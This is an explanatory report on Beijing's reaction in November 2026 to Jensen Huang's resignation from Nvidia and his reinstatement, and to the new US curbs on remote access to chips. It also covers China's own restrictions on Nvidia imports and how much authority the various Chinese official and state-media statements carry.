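# China's response to Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and to new US chip curbs, November 2026

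## Nvidia, the US chip controls and who speaks for Beijing

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after US press reports linked him to a Chinese businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Four days later, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips. Beijing denied the spying allegation, accused the United States of inventing it as a pretext for technology restrictions, and threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Huang returned as chief executive before the end of the month.

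The dates of American events up to the resignation come from AFP's *AI and spies* (2026). The dates of the comeback come from Chan and Ortutay's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback* (2026), and those of the Shenzhen summit come from Sputnik's Chinese-language news item *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026).

- 29 October: The New York Times reports that US intelligence officials had concluded that a businesswoman close to Huang was passing information to Beijing.
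- 30 October: Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, calls the reports smears.
- 31 October: President Donald Trump voices support for Huang.
- 9 November: Nvidia's board announces an inquiry after Huang acknowledges an affair; Guo rejects the spying allegation again.
- 12 November: Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, accuses Washington of using spy stories as a pretext.
- 12 November: Huang resigns, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, takes over for the interim.
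- 13 November: Global Times, a state-run newspaper, publishes an unsigned commentary on the resignation.
- 16 November: The US Commerce Department files its rule on remote access to advanced chips.
- 16 November: Trump says he "would certainly not mind" Huang's return.
- 17 November: China's foreign and commerce ministries condemn the rule.
- 17 November: Nvidia's board turns down Huang's offer to come back.
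- 18–19 November: China hosts the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen.
- 23 November: The board reinstates Huang by a unanimous vote, citing input from the US government, as Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported.
- 24 November: A commentary on his return, Global Times' *Jensen Huang’s dramatic reinstatement* (2026), calls the affair a "farce" that US media started.

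### What Nvidia sells and what Washington controls

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw images for video games. Training a large AI model requires the same kind of work, repeatedly multiplying huge tables of numbers, and a developer may run tens of thousands of linked GPUs for months to do it. Running the finished model for users takes more GPUs. The chips a company can get therefore limit the models it can build. Ng (2026) noted in *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?* that Nvidia became the leading supplier during Huang's 33 years in charge.

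Since October 2022 the US government has used that dependence against China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for the most advanced AI models, both civilian and military.

The controls work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, keeps a list of sensitive goods with a code for each type. Advanced AI chips fall under the code 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. The US measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. The formula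 includes bit length because chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a count of operations alone would give them a higher score for less precise work. A seller of a controlled chip has to check the destination and the user. China, including Hong Kong, is in the group of countries under a US arms embargo, so a sale there needs a licence, which BIS can refuse.

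American jurisdiction does not stop at the American border. The rules also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers inside a country. Through the "foreign direct product rule" BIS extends them to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which takes in Nvidia's own chips, since its main manufacturer is in Taiwan. Chinese officials call this "long-arm jurisdiction". Guo used the phrase on 17 November, in the briefing behind Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The controls had a gap all the same. They applied to hardware, and a Chinese company could rent time on chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The rule of 16 November aimed at this remote access. (The press release from BIS (2026) bears the date of 15 November, a Sunday; the filing came on the Monday.)

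US policy has been erratic since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and put controls on the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, so companies spent eighteen months unsure which parts still applied.

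After the 2022 rules, Nvidia designed a processor that met the new limits, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the Trump administration was demanding licences for some of the chips the company still sold in China. By August the administration was granting licences to Nvidia and its rival AMD in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's licences were for the H20, a chip it had weakened for the Chinese market.

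Later in 2025 Trump went further and cleared sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not cut down for that market. He did so over the objections of hawks in both parties who feared that Beijing would win the AI race, according to AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). Trump had therefore loosened restrictions a year before Beijing accused Washington of seeking a pretext for them. The clearance did not guarantee Nvidia any sales in China, where the authorities had their own limits on its chips.

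### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang had spent years arguing against the curbs and, as Ng reported, lobbied Trump personally to ease them. He had an obvious commercial interest, but he argued that easing them would benefit the United States. In October 2025 he told an interviewer from Citadel Securities, a trading firm, that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China and that it was a mistake not to have them build on American technology. He warned that a policy that harms China can harm the United States more. He also said a ban would cost American companies revenue and give Chinese competitors a reason to develop replacements.

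Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to zero. He blamed "whatever policy we implemented" and named no administration. But American controls alone do not explain the fall. Washington had been granting licences again for about two months when he spoke, and Ma noted reports that Chinese regulators had told domestic companies not to buy the chips Nvidia designed to meet US rules.

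Much of the dispute between Huang and the hawks depends on what China would do if it could not buy American chips. If Chinese firms would develop their own at the same pace with or without a ban, selling to them brings in revenue but does nothing to slow a rival. If a ban would speed them up, Huang has a point. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar who advises China's foreign ministry, gave Ng some support for each view. He said China was committed to making its own semiconductors whatever Washington did. But he also said there were competing camps inside China, and tighter US controls would strengthen the one that wants to stop relying on American chips.

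Because of this record, a scandal about Huang's private life became a chip policy issue within days. He was among the most vocal advocates in Washington of continued sales to China, and US lawmakers were already pressing for stricter controls when he resigned.

### Who speaks for Beijing

Foreign headlines often use "China says" regardless of who in China made the statement. People who study Chinese foreign policy distinguish between sources more carefully. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that the American scholar Michael Swaine sorts Chinese sources by their authority, with a middle category he calls "quasi-authoritative". 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* cautions that such lists are incomplete, but readers can learn much about a statement's authority by asking whether a state body put its name to it and whether that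 body chose to speak or was responding to a question.

A ministry's prepared statement commits the government most, because officials choose its subject, timing and wording. On 17 November a commerce ministry spokesperson warned that China "will take countermeasures" if the US side insisted on going its own way. The ministry runs China's own export controls, so it has the means to follow through, but the commitment was conditional and the spokesperson named neither a measure nor a date. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) includes the warning, but the newspaper was only relaying the ministry's words, so the outlet is a poor guide to how much weight the statement carries.

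A spokesperson's answer at a foreign ministry briefing is also official and on the record, but a reporter chooses the topic. AFP raised the Huang story on 30 October and the BBC raised it on 12 November. The length of an answer gives some idea of how much the ministry wants to say. Guo's reply to AFP, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 30, 2026* (2026), is two short sentences. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026) records three sentences from Mao on the spying allegation. It also records her reply to the state broadcaster China National Radio, which set out six numbered objections to a joint Belgian and Chilean bid to host the bodies of a UN ocean treaty. Such answers establish the government's position but seldom promise action. The usual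 formula, "necessary measures", leaves every option open, including doing nothing.

Xinhua is China's state news agency. Ding's *Telling Real News from Propaganda* records that the US State Department designated it and four other Chinese outlets as operatives of the Chinese state in February 2020. Its reports of briefings mostly repeat what officials said. Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026), for example, consists of a sentence of context and Guo's denial of 9 November. Such a report carries only as much official authority as the person it quotes.

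Global Times needs more careful reading. It belongs to the group that publishes People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and is far more combative than the ministries. Many of its news articles rely on quoted experts. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, and Chen Jing of a technology research institute. Formally they speak for themselves, although the editors choose whom to call, and the government can let their arguments circulate without having to answer for them. The article also repeats Mao's official answer from the day before, so readers have to separate official statements from expert opinion paragraph by paragraph.

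An unsigned commentary, such as Global Times' *Today Jensen Huang, tomorrow who?* (2026), represents the newspaper rather than one writer. It may carry slightly more authority than a signed piece, since The China Project ranks commentary that a committee produces or approves above articles by individual scholars or party members, but who approved this one is not public. People's Daily runs commentaries on foreign affairs under the pen name "Zhong Sheng", which sounds like "voice of China" and seems to belong to the paper's international department. Swaine first called these quasi-authoritative, but later considered them "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source. An opinion column in Global Times can hardly rank higher. It is decent evidence of which arguments the party's press is willing to spread, but it does not commit any ministry to a position.

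### The foreign ministry's English transcripts

Foreign ministry spokespeople answer in Chinese, and the ministry later publishes its own English text, which Chinese embassies repost. Global Times had Guo's answer online at 16:11 on 30 October, while the ministry's English transcript is marked 19:00, so staff have time to edit. *'Translators and traitors'* (Bell 2022), a study from an Australian research institute, found that the ministry's translations vary in quality and often rest on edited paraphrases of what a speaker said.

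According to Bell, the two versions differ because the Chinese text has to satisfy an audience at home, while the English is for foreigners and can be milder. In August 2022 a spokesman accused the United States, in Chinese, of having "wantonly launched" wars, but the official English said only "launched". Sometimes the English is harsher. The official translation of Xi Jinping's 2022 warning over Taiwan said that those who play with fire "will perish by it", where Bell thinks "will get burned" would have been enough. The political scientist Sabine Mokry compared Chinese foreign-policy documents from 2013 to 2019 with their official translations and found discrepancies in nearly half, though the core policy aims were intact, according to MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate*. She did not study briefing transcripts, so the proportion may be different for them.

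Official transcripts can also omit whole exchanges. At a briefing in May 2012, 14 of the 18 questions concerned the expulsion of Melissa Chan, an Al Jazeera correspondent. AP's *China ignores questions on expelled journalist* reported that the official transcript included only the other four. A subject's absence from a transcript therefore doesn't mean that nobody asked about it.

The versions of Guo's first denial differ slightly in wording but not in substance. The ministry's English reads, "Relevant reports are unsubstantiated. They are nothing but smears against China." AFP's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) has "groundless speculation", and Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report* (2026) has only "groundless". The Chinese headline of 李's *美媒称黄仁勋成为涉华情报人员接触目标* (2026) uses two near-synonyms, 污蔑抹黑, roughly "slander and blacken", which the ministry's translators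 reduced to "smears".

In the ministry's English version of her 12 November answer, Mao told Washington to stop using spy stories as a pretext for "technology restrictions". AFP and Ng both quote her as saying "blockade" or "blockades", which is much harsher. That two news organisations chose the stronger word suggests the ministry softened its English version, which would fit the pattern Bell described.

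## How China itself restricted Nvidia chips, July 2025 to early November 2026

Chinese authorities had themselves been limiting purchases of Nvidia's chips for more than a year when Mao accused Washington of a technology blockade in November 2026. They took two steps publicly, a summons over the H20 chip and a competition inquiry, so official texts exist for both. They took the rest through private notices, customs lists and import approvals, which are known mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg or the Financial Times.

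### The welcome in July 2025

In mid-July 2025 Beijing and Nvidia seemed to be on excellent terms. Huang was in Beijing for a supply chain expo, and that week Nvidia announced that Washington would again license sales of the H20, three months after halting them. Catterall (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘doing our best’ to serve China* that Huang praised China's "super-fast" innovation and told journalists that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would keep investing. The commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met him on 17 July. Wang hoped that Nvidia would keep providing Chinese customers with "high-quality and reliable products and services", according to *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing*, a post on Geopolitechs, a blog about Chinese technology policy.

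At the expo's opening, Vice-Premier He Lifeng called on countries to oppose the "over-securitisation" of trade, meaning the treatment of ordinary commerce as a threat to national security. He named no country, though Catterall took the speech as criticism of Trump. Two weeks later, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on security grounds.

The commerce ministry was already distancing itself from the H20 during Huang's visit. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that Washington included the chip in a trade deal under which China resumed shipments of rare-earth magnets. On 18 July the ministry responded that the United States had decided on the sales by itself, according to the full translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). On that account, Beijing had not asked for the chip, so it owed nothing in return and could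 turn it down.

In the same statement, the ministry complained about American guidance, issued that May, against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It accused Washington of "wielding administrative power to distort fair market competition". Within a month, Chinese authorities were themselves steering buyers away from Nvidia.

### The H20 summons and the notices to buyers

Lutnick had contributed to the tension by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also suggested that selling it would hold back Huawei in its home market. On 21 July China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned on social media that foreign chips might contain "backdoors", hidden ways for a manufacturer to control a device or extract data from it. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips.

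On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice. The regulator justified the summons by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It said it was acting to protect Chinese users' network and data security. The state-run China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) repeated that purpose without adding evidence.

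Nvidia denied the charge the same day. It said that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them, as Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported. (Despite the headline, the regulator summoned the company and not Huang in person.)

The American plans were real. In May two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring ways to verify where chips are. But the bill had not moved since its introduction. Checking a chip's location is also different from being able to switch it off, and the regulator offered no technical evidence that the H20 allowed either. Its case gave reasonable grounds for worrying about future Nvidia chips but little evidence against the H20 itself.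 Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice, but even he spoke in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) of what would follow "if" the chips really had such risks.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, a negligible sum for Nvidia. The greater risk was a formal cybersecurity review, like the one the same regulator opened in March 2023 into Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Micron failed that review seven weeks later, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Private firms with no such obligation also became wary of them. Chinese officials had not mentioned a formal review of Nvidia, but buyers planning data centres had reason to consider the possibility.

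Officials soon followed the hint with more direct advice, though not a ban. Over several weeks they sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. That focus fitted the security explanation fairly well, because a state that fears foreign backdoors would protect its own computers first.

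Later steps fit the backdoor explanation less well. Kahn (2025) reported in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure* that by September the authorities required publicly owned data centres to source more than half of their chips from domestic producers. Under that quota, the suspect chips could still make up almost half of a data centre's supply. The quota does guarantee sales to Huawei and to smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon and Moore Threads.

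By the spring of 2026 Beijing was telling its largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, Beijing's argument, which did not mention security, was that chips from Huawei and Cambricon now performed as well on the relevant work.

### The competition inquiry

The second public case against Nvidia began earlier, on 9 December 2024, when China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, opened an inquiry into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The roughly $7 billion deal had closed in 2020 with the regulator's conditional approval. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5 per cent on the news, cutting its market value by some $89 billion. Caixin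 Global (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that it "competes on merit".

The regulator had attached seven conditions to its approval and kept two of them confidential. Under the public ones Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with those of competitors, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026), a Reuters report. (Its headline refers to a claim by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China. Reuters could not establish whether the arrangement he described was one of the two confidential conditions.)

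On 15 September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law and the terms of the 2020 approval, according to *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) by the state broadcaster CGTN. The announcement was one sentence long, according to an AP report carried by PBS. The regulator named no punishment and said only that it would carry out "further investigation". Kahn put the possible fine at 1 to 5 per cent of the previous year's sales in China, while Caixin Global gave the legal ceiling as 10 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

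Nvidia later said in regulatory filings that the findings concerned its compliance with US export controls, which required it to supply China with less powerful products. If that is right, the company could not have obeyed both governments, because the Chinese conditions required it to treat Chinese customers like any others and American law barred it from selling them its best chips. Beijing objects to "long-arm jurisdiction", but its own regulator would then be penalising an American company for obeying American law. The regulator has published no final findings to check Nvidia's account against.

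Many analysts saw the case as a bargaining tactic, and the timing supports that view. The inquiry opened days after Washington tightened controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The preliminary finding came while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The weekend before the finding, Beijing had opened an anti-dumping case over another type of American chip.

Better evidence came that autumn, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on their trade deal listed, among China's commitments, an end to its investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust investigations. Lowenkron (2025) reported the commitment from the same document, so the evidence for it comes only from the American side. If Chinese negotiators did offer to drop the investigations in return for American concessions,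 someone in Beijing saw the investigations as something to bargain with.

More than a year later, the regulator had yet to publish its conclusions in the Nvidia case, as Stan (2026) noted on 3 December 2026 in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*. The White House had not named Nvidia in that commitment, so Beijing may never have understood it to cover this inquiry. Beijing may also have found it more useful to leave the case open.

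### The RTX 5090D V2 ban in May 2026

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was not letting them buy it. Trump said publicly that Beijing was blocking the purchases.

Trump then made a state visit to Beijing. Huang was not on the original guest list, but Trump called him and he boarded Air Force One during a refuelling stop in Alaska on 13 May. On 15 May, while Huang was in Beijing, Chinese customs added Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods.

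The 5090D V2 is a graphics card for gamers and 3D animators. Nvidia had introduced it in August 2025 as a version of its top gaming card that met US export rules, with less memory and lower bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor). It kept the Blackwell design, which is newer than the H200's. AI developers who could not get Nvidia's data-centre chips were buying the cards and installing them in racks. The ban therefore closed a way around both Chinese and US restrictions.

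The Financial Times based its report on a document and two people who knew of the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Chinese customs published no notice and gave no reason. Tom's Hardware suggested that Beijing was signalling that it did not need America's weakened chips. The Next Web also said the signal mattered more than the money, since it estimated that the card made up a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

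Huang had joined the trip only two days earlier, so officials would have had to move very quickly to choose the date as a snub to him. They had much longer to plan around Trump. Huang told Bloomberg TV that he thought the market would open "over time".

### The chips in Hong Kong

The market opened slightly that summer. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Beijing wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

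ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance under its American licence at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

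On 6 November 2026 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports (published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in the preceding months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. If The Information's ceiling was correct, the number waiting in Hong Kong was three times the total Beijing meant to admit.

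Two unnamed sources are weak evidence for such a large figure, and nobody in a position to confirm it did so. Nvidia, four large Chinese AI companies, China's industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) did not answer Reuters' questions. But the August reports and Trump's complaint in May also suggest a large backlog, so its existence is more credible than its exact size.

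An AFP reporter raised the story at the foreign ministry's briefing three days later. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026), Guo called China's position on "the U.S. export of chips to China" consistent and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" for anything specific. He did not dispute the figure, but he spoke about US exports when the reporter had asked what China was letting in. The "competent authorities" were most likely the two bodies that had not responded to Reuters.

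Guo took the same line on 18 November, after Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping such chips to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported. He replied that China had explained its position of principle many times, according to *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

### Contradiction or self-reliance

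Beijing never published a policy that ties these steps together, but its rules for the H200 suggest one. It admitted small numbers of the chip for training, where Chinese alternatives cannot yet match it, and tried to keep inference for domestic suppliers. Beijing appears to have been rationing imports to help its own chip industry grow without letting its AI companies fall too far behind, since retaliation alone would have meant a complete ban and open trade would have meant no limits.

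Fear of dependence on American chips also favored restrictions, and American officials had given Beijing good reason for that fear. After Washington let H20 sales resume, Lutnick said this was partly to keep China from replacing American chips completely. According to Kahn, the logic of keeping Chinese companies on Nvidia's hardware was that it gave the United States a "strategic stranglehold" it could use in trade talks or even in a war.

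Bargaining explains the competition inquiry better than it explains China's restrictions on the H200. Beijing could have withheld approval to win concessions from Trump, who wanted those sales. But it asked for nothing in return, and it kept rationing the chip after the May summit.

Whether China's limits contradict Beijing's complaint about American curbs depends on which complaint is meant. Chinese officials object that Washington has no business deciding which chips Chinese companies may buy, and a government can hold that view while deciding the same thing itself. On this narrow version of the complaint, Guo's use of "consistent" is defensible.

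China's broader complaint is weaker, because the principles it invokes against Washington should also apply to its own conduct. He Lifeng condemned the use of security as a pretext in trade, and the commerce ministry condemned administrative interference in fair competition. Chinese regulators then warned of a security risk without publishing evidence, steered buyers towards Huawei and banned a graphics card without giving a reason.

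China's own limits also bear on any claim about how much the American controls hurt. By the end of October 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, a server with eight H200s was being offered in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Chinese buyers could fairly blame Washington for the Blackwell price, since it still barred those chips, but the H200 was scarce mainly because their own government would not let it in.

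## The spying reports and the foreign ministry's denials, 29 October to 11 November

In late October 2026, Beijing was still blocking most imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American officials considered Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an intelligence asset. An asset is someone who gives a spy agency information, usually without being on its staff. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen and is not related to Jensen Huang. The newspaper described her as a top executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and reported that American surveillance of her had revealed that she was close to him.

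### What the anonymous sources alleged

The first report relied on interviews with anonymous people who had been in briefings about the surveillance, according to *Nvidia chief seen as target of China spy plot* (2026), a summary on the website ChinaTechNews. These people told reporters that American agencies had judged that Alice Huang was sending information to Beijing. She did not respond, and the White House, the CIA and the National Security Agency declined to comment. The newspaper also reported that Trump had heard the findings and chosen not to act, because he was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and complicating trade with China.

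On 6 November, a second New York Times report named the agency as the Ministry of State Security, which had warned Chinese users about "backdoors" in foreign chips the year before. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* summarised the newspaper's account of a memo that circulated among Trump's top policymakers in the spring. According to the memo, Chinese intelligence had recruited the businesswoman to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to get Huang to press for China to receive Nvidia's most advanced processors. The Republican leaders of three House committees asked Huang to explain in private his dealings with her. The Financial Times published its own reporting on the link between the two.

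On 22 November, The New York Times gave dates for Alice Huang's contact with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, which its sources said lasted from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. American officials were still trying to establish the extent of her work with Chinese intelligence, according to *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), the version republished by The Straits Times.

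A named agency, a memo and a period of contact make the allegation more credible than it was in the first report. But all these details come from people describing intelligence that the public has not seen. Contact with an intelligence officer also doesn't show what she told the officer, or whether she knew anything valuable. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thought the key questions were whether Huang knew of any espionage and whether sensitive information had leaked. Those questions "require evidence rather than speculation", he told AP in *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (ABC News, 2026).

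Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that customers like Megaspeed received "ordinary business information" and nothing relevant to national security. He also said that customers do not ask Nvidia to lobby Washington over China, and that Beijing had "strictly limited imports of our data center products". The import limits lend his denial some support, because a government that leaves hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong seems unlikely to sponsor a campaign to get more Nvidia chips. However, the memo reportedly concerned Nvidia's most advanced processors, which Washington still barred from China, so Beijing had never had to decide whether to admit them. A spy agency could also want technical details of American chips whether or not Chinese companies were buying any.

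### Megaspeed

The story was about chip policy as well as espionage because of Megaspeed. The company began buying Nvidia chips in 2024 and spent billions of dollars on them, which surprised many in the industry because it had no visible track record. According to TechSpot, Alice Huang belonged to a group of companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that had moved from mobile video games into data centres. The group was also tied to China's defence sector through an investment in a cybersecurity subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a large maker of military technology.

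Megaspeed built data centres in South-east Asia and rented out their computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. This remote access concerned American officials, but it was lawful at the time because the controls did not yet cover it. The officials also suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips had been smuggled into China, a diversion that would break American law. The New York Times' sources said that the evidence included shipping records, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia replied that it had already debunked claims that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

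The smuggling allegations could be true even if the spying allegations are false, and vice versa. A company can divert chips purely for profit, and an informant need not handle any hardware. The allegations appeared in the same articles because American officials connected both to the same woman, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one activity for evidence of the other.

Her position at the company is also disputed. Megaspeed told The New York Times in October that its "current leadership" took the matter "extremely seriously", and in November it said that Alice Huang had officially left on 30 August 2025. If so, she had left fourteen months before the first report called her an executive there. The newspaper's sources said that companies formerly affiliated with her were still buying Nvidia chips in 2026.

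### Huang's admission and Nvidia's inquiry

On Sunday 8 November Huang told Nvidia's employees by email that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The email, which the company published as *A Message to Our Company*, did not name the woman. Huang wrote that he would cooperate fully with an investigation into "the national security concerns raised in news reports".

Nvidia's board announced that investigation the same day, citing reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". A committee of independent directors would oversee it, with help from outside lawyers. The board also said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised, and that it had confidence in Huang. The investigation had only just begun, so this was the board's initial position, not a finding. Two days later Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H.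 Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. On 23 November the board concluded that Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026), but it did not rule on what Alice Huang had done.

Neither the email nor the board's statement links the affair to Alice Huang. The New York Times reported that Jensen Huang had acknowledged that link to the board. Before then, he had described his contacts with her as normal dealings with a customer, and Rizzo had called their meetings "not unusual". The change of story does not show whether there was espionage, but it makes Nvidia's other assurances harder to trust.

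### Guo's answers of 30 October and 9 November

China's first official response came from its embassy in Washington. In a statement to The New York Times for its original report, embassy spokesman Liu Chang accused the United States of a campaign of "groundless smears and slanders". Guo Jiakun used much the same words in Beijing the next day, so officials may have agreed on the wording before any reporter asked him about it.

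On 30 October AFP asked Guo about the newspaper's claim that a Chinese executive was close to Huang and that American intelligence agencies regarded her as working for China. It asked whether China was aware of the matter and what comment it had. Guo commented but did not say whether China was aware. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, republished the full question from Beijing Daily.

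News of Huang's admission reached China early on Monday 9 November, and AFP questioned the Chinese Foreign Ministry again that afternoon. According to the ministry's transcript, AFP said that Nvidia had opened an inquiry after Huang admitted an affair with a woman who American officials said worked for Chinese intelligence. The question combined Huang's public admission with the newspaper's identification of the woman. The ministry noted that NBC had asked a similar question. Guo replied that the ministry had already responded, and then rejected the "Chinese spy" allegation.

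Both answers use the same two Chinese phrases. 捕风捉影, literally "to catch the wind and clutch at shadows", describes claims with almost no basis. 污蔑抹黑 means "slander and blacken".

| | 30 October | 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 有关报道捕风捉影，纯属对中国的污蔑抹黑 | 所谓中国间谍的论调纯属捕风捉影，污蔑抹黑 |
| Literal translation | The reports in question catch wind and clutch at shadows, and are purely slander and blackening of China | The so-called Chinese spy talk is purely catching wind and clutching at shadows, slander and blackening |
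| Foreign ministry's English | "unsubstantiated", "nothing but smears against China" | "purely unsubstantiated and directed at smearing China" |
| State media's English | Global Times: "groundless", "nothing but a smear against China" | Xinhua: "groundless", "nothing but a smear against China" |
| Foreign news agency's English | AFP: "groundless speculation", "an attempt to smear China" | AP in ABC News: "unsubstantiated", "nothing but smears against China" |

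AFP's "groundless speculation" comes closest to the image in the Chinese. The ministry's "unsubstantiated" is the mildest choice, because it can describe a claim that just hasn't been proved yet, while "groundless" means that the claim has no basis. The ministry used the word both times, so it is probably a standard translation, but it is milder than the Chinese, like several of the official translations that Bell examined.

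The ministry's English version quotes Guo as saying on 9 November that it had responded "last week", but its 30 October response came the week before that. Sputnik's Chinese service quotes him as saying only 此前 ("previously"), which fits better. "Last week" may be a mistranslation, or Guo may have meant another answer, perhaps one given after the 6 November report.

Even the Chinese reports differ in wording, so single characters don't deserve much weight. For "against China" in the October answer, China News Service, a state agency, has 对华 instead of the longer 对中国的. The meaning is the same, but one of the two versions is not verbatim.

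### What the words deny

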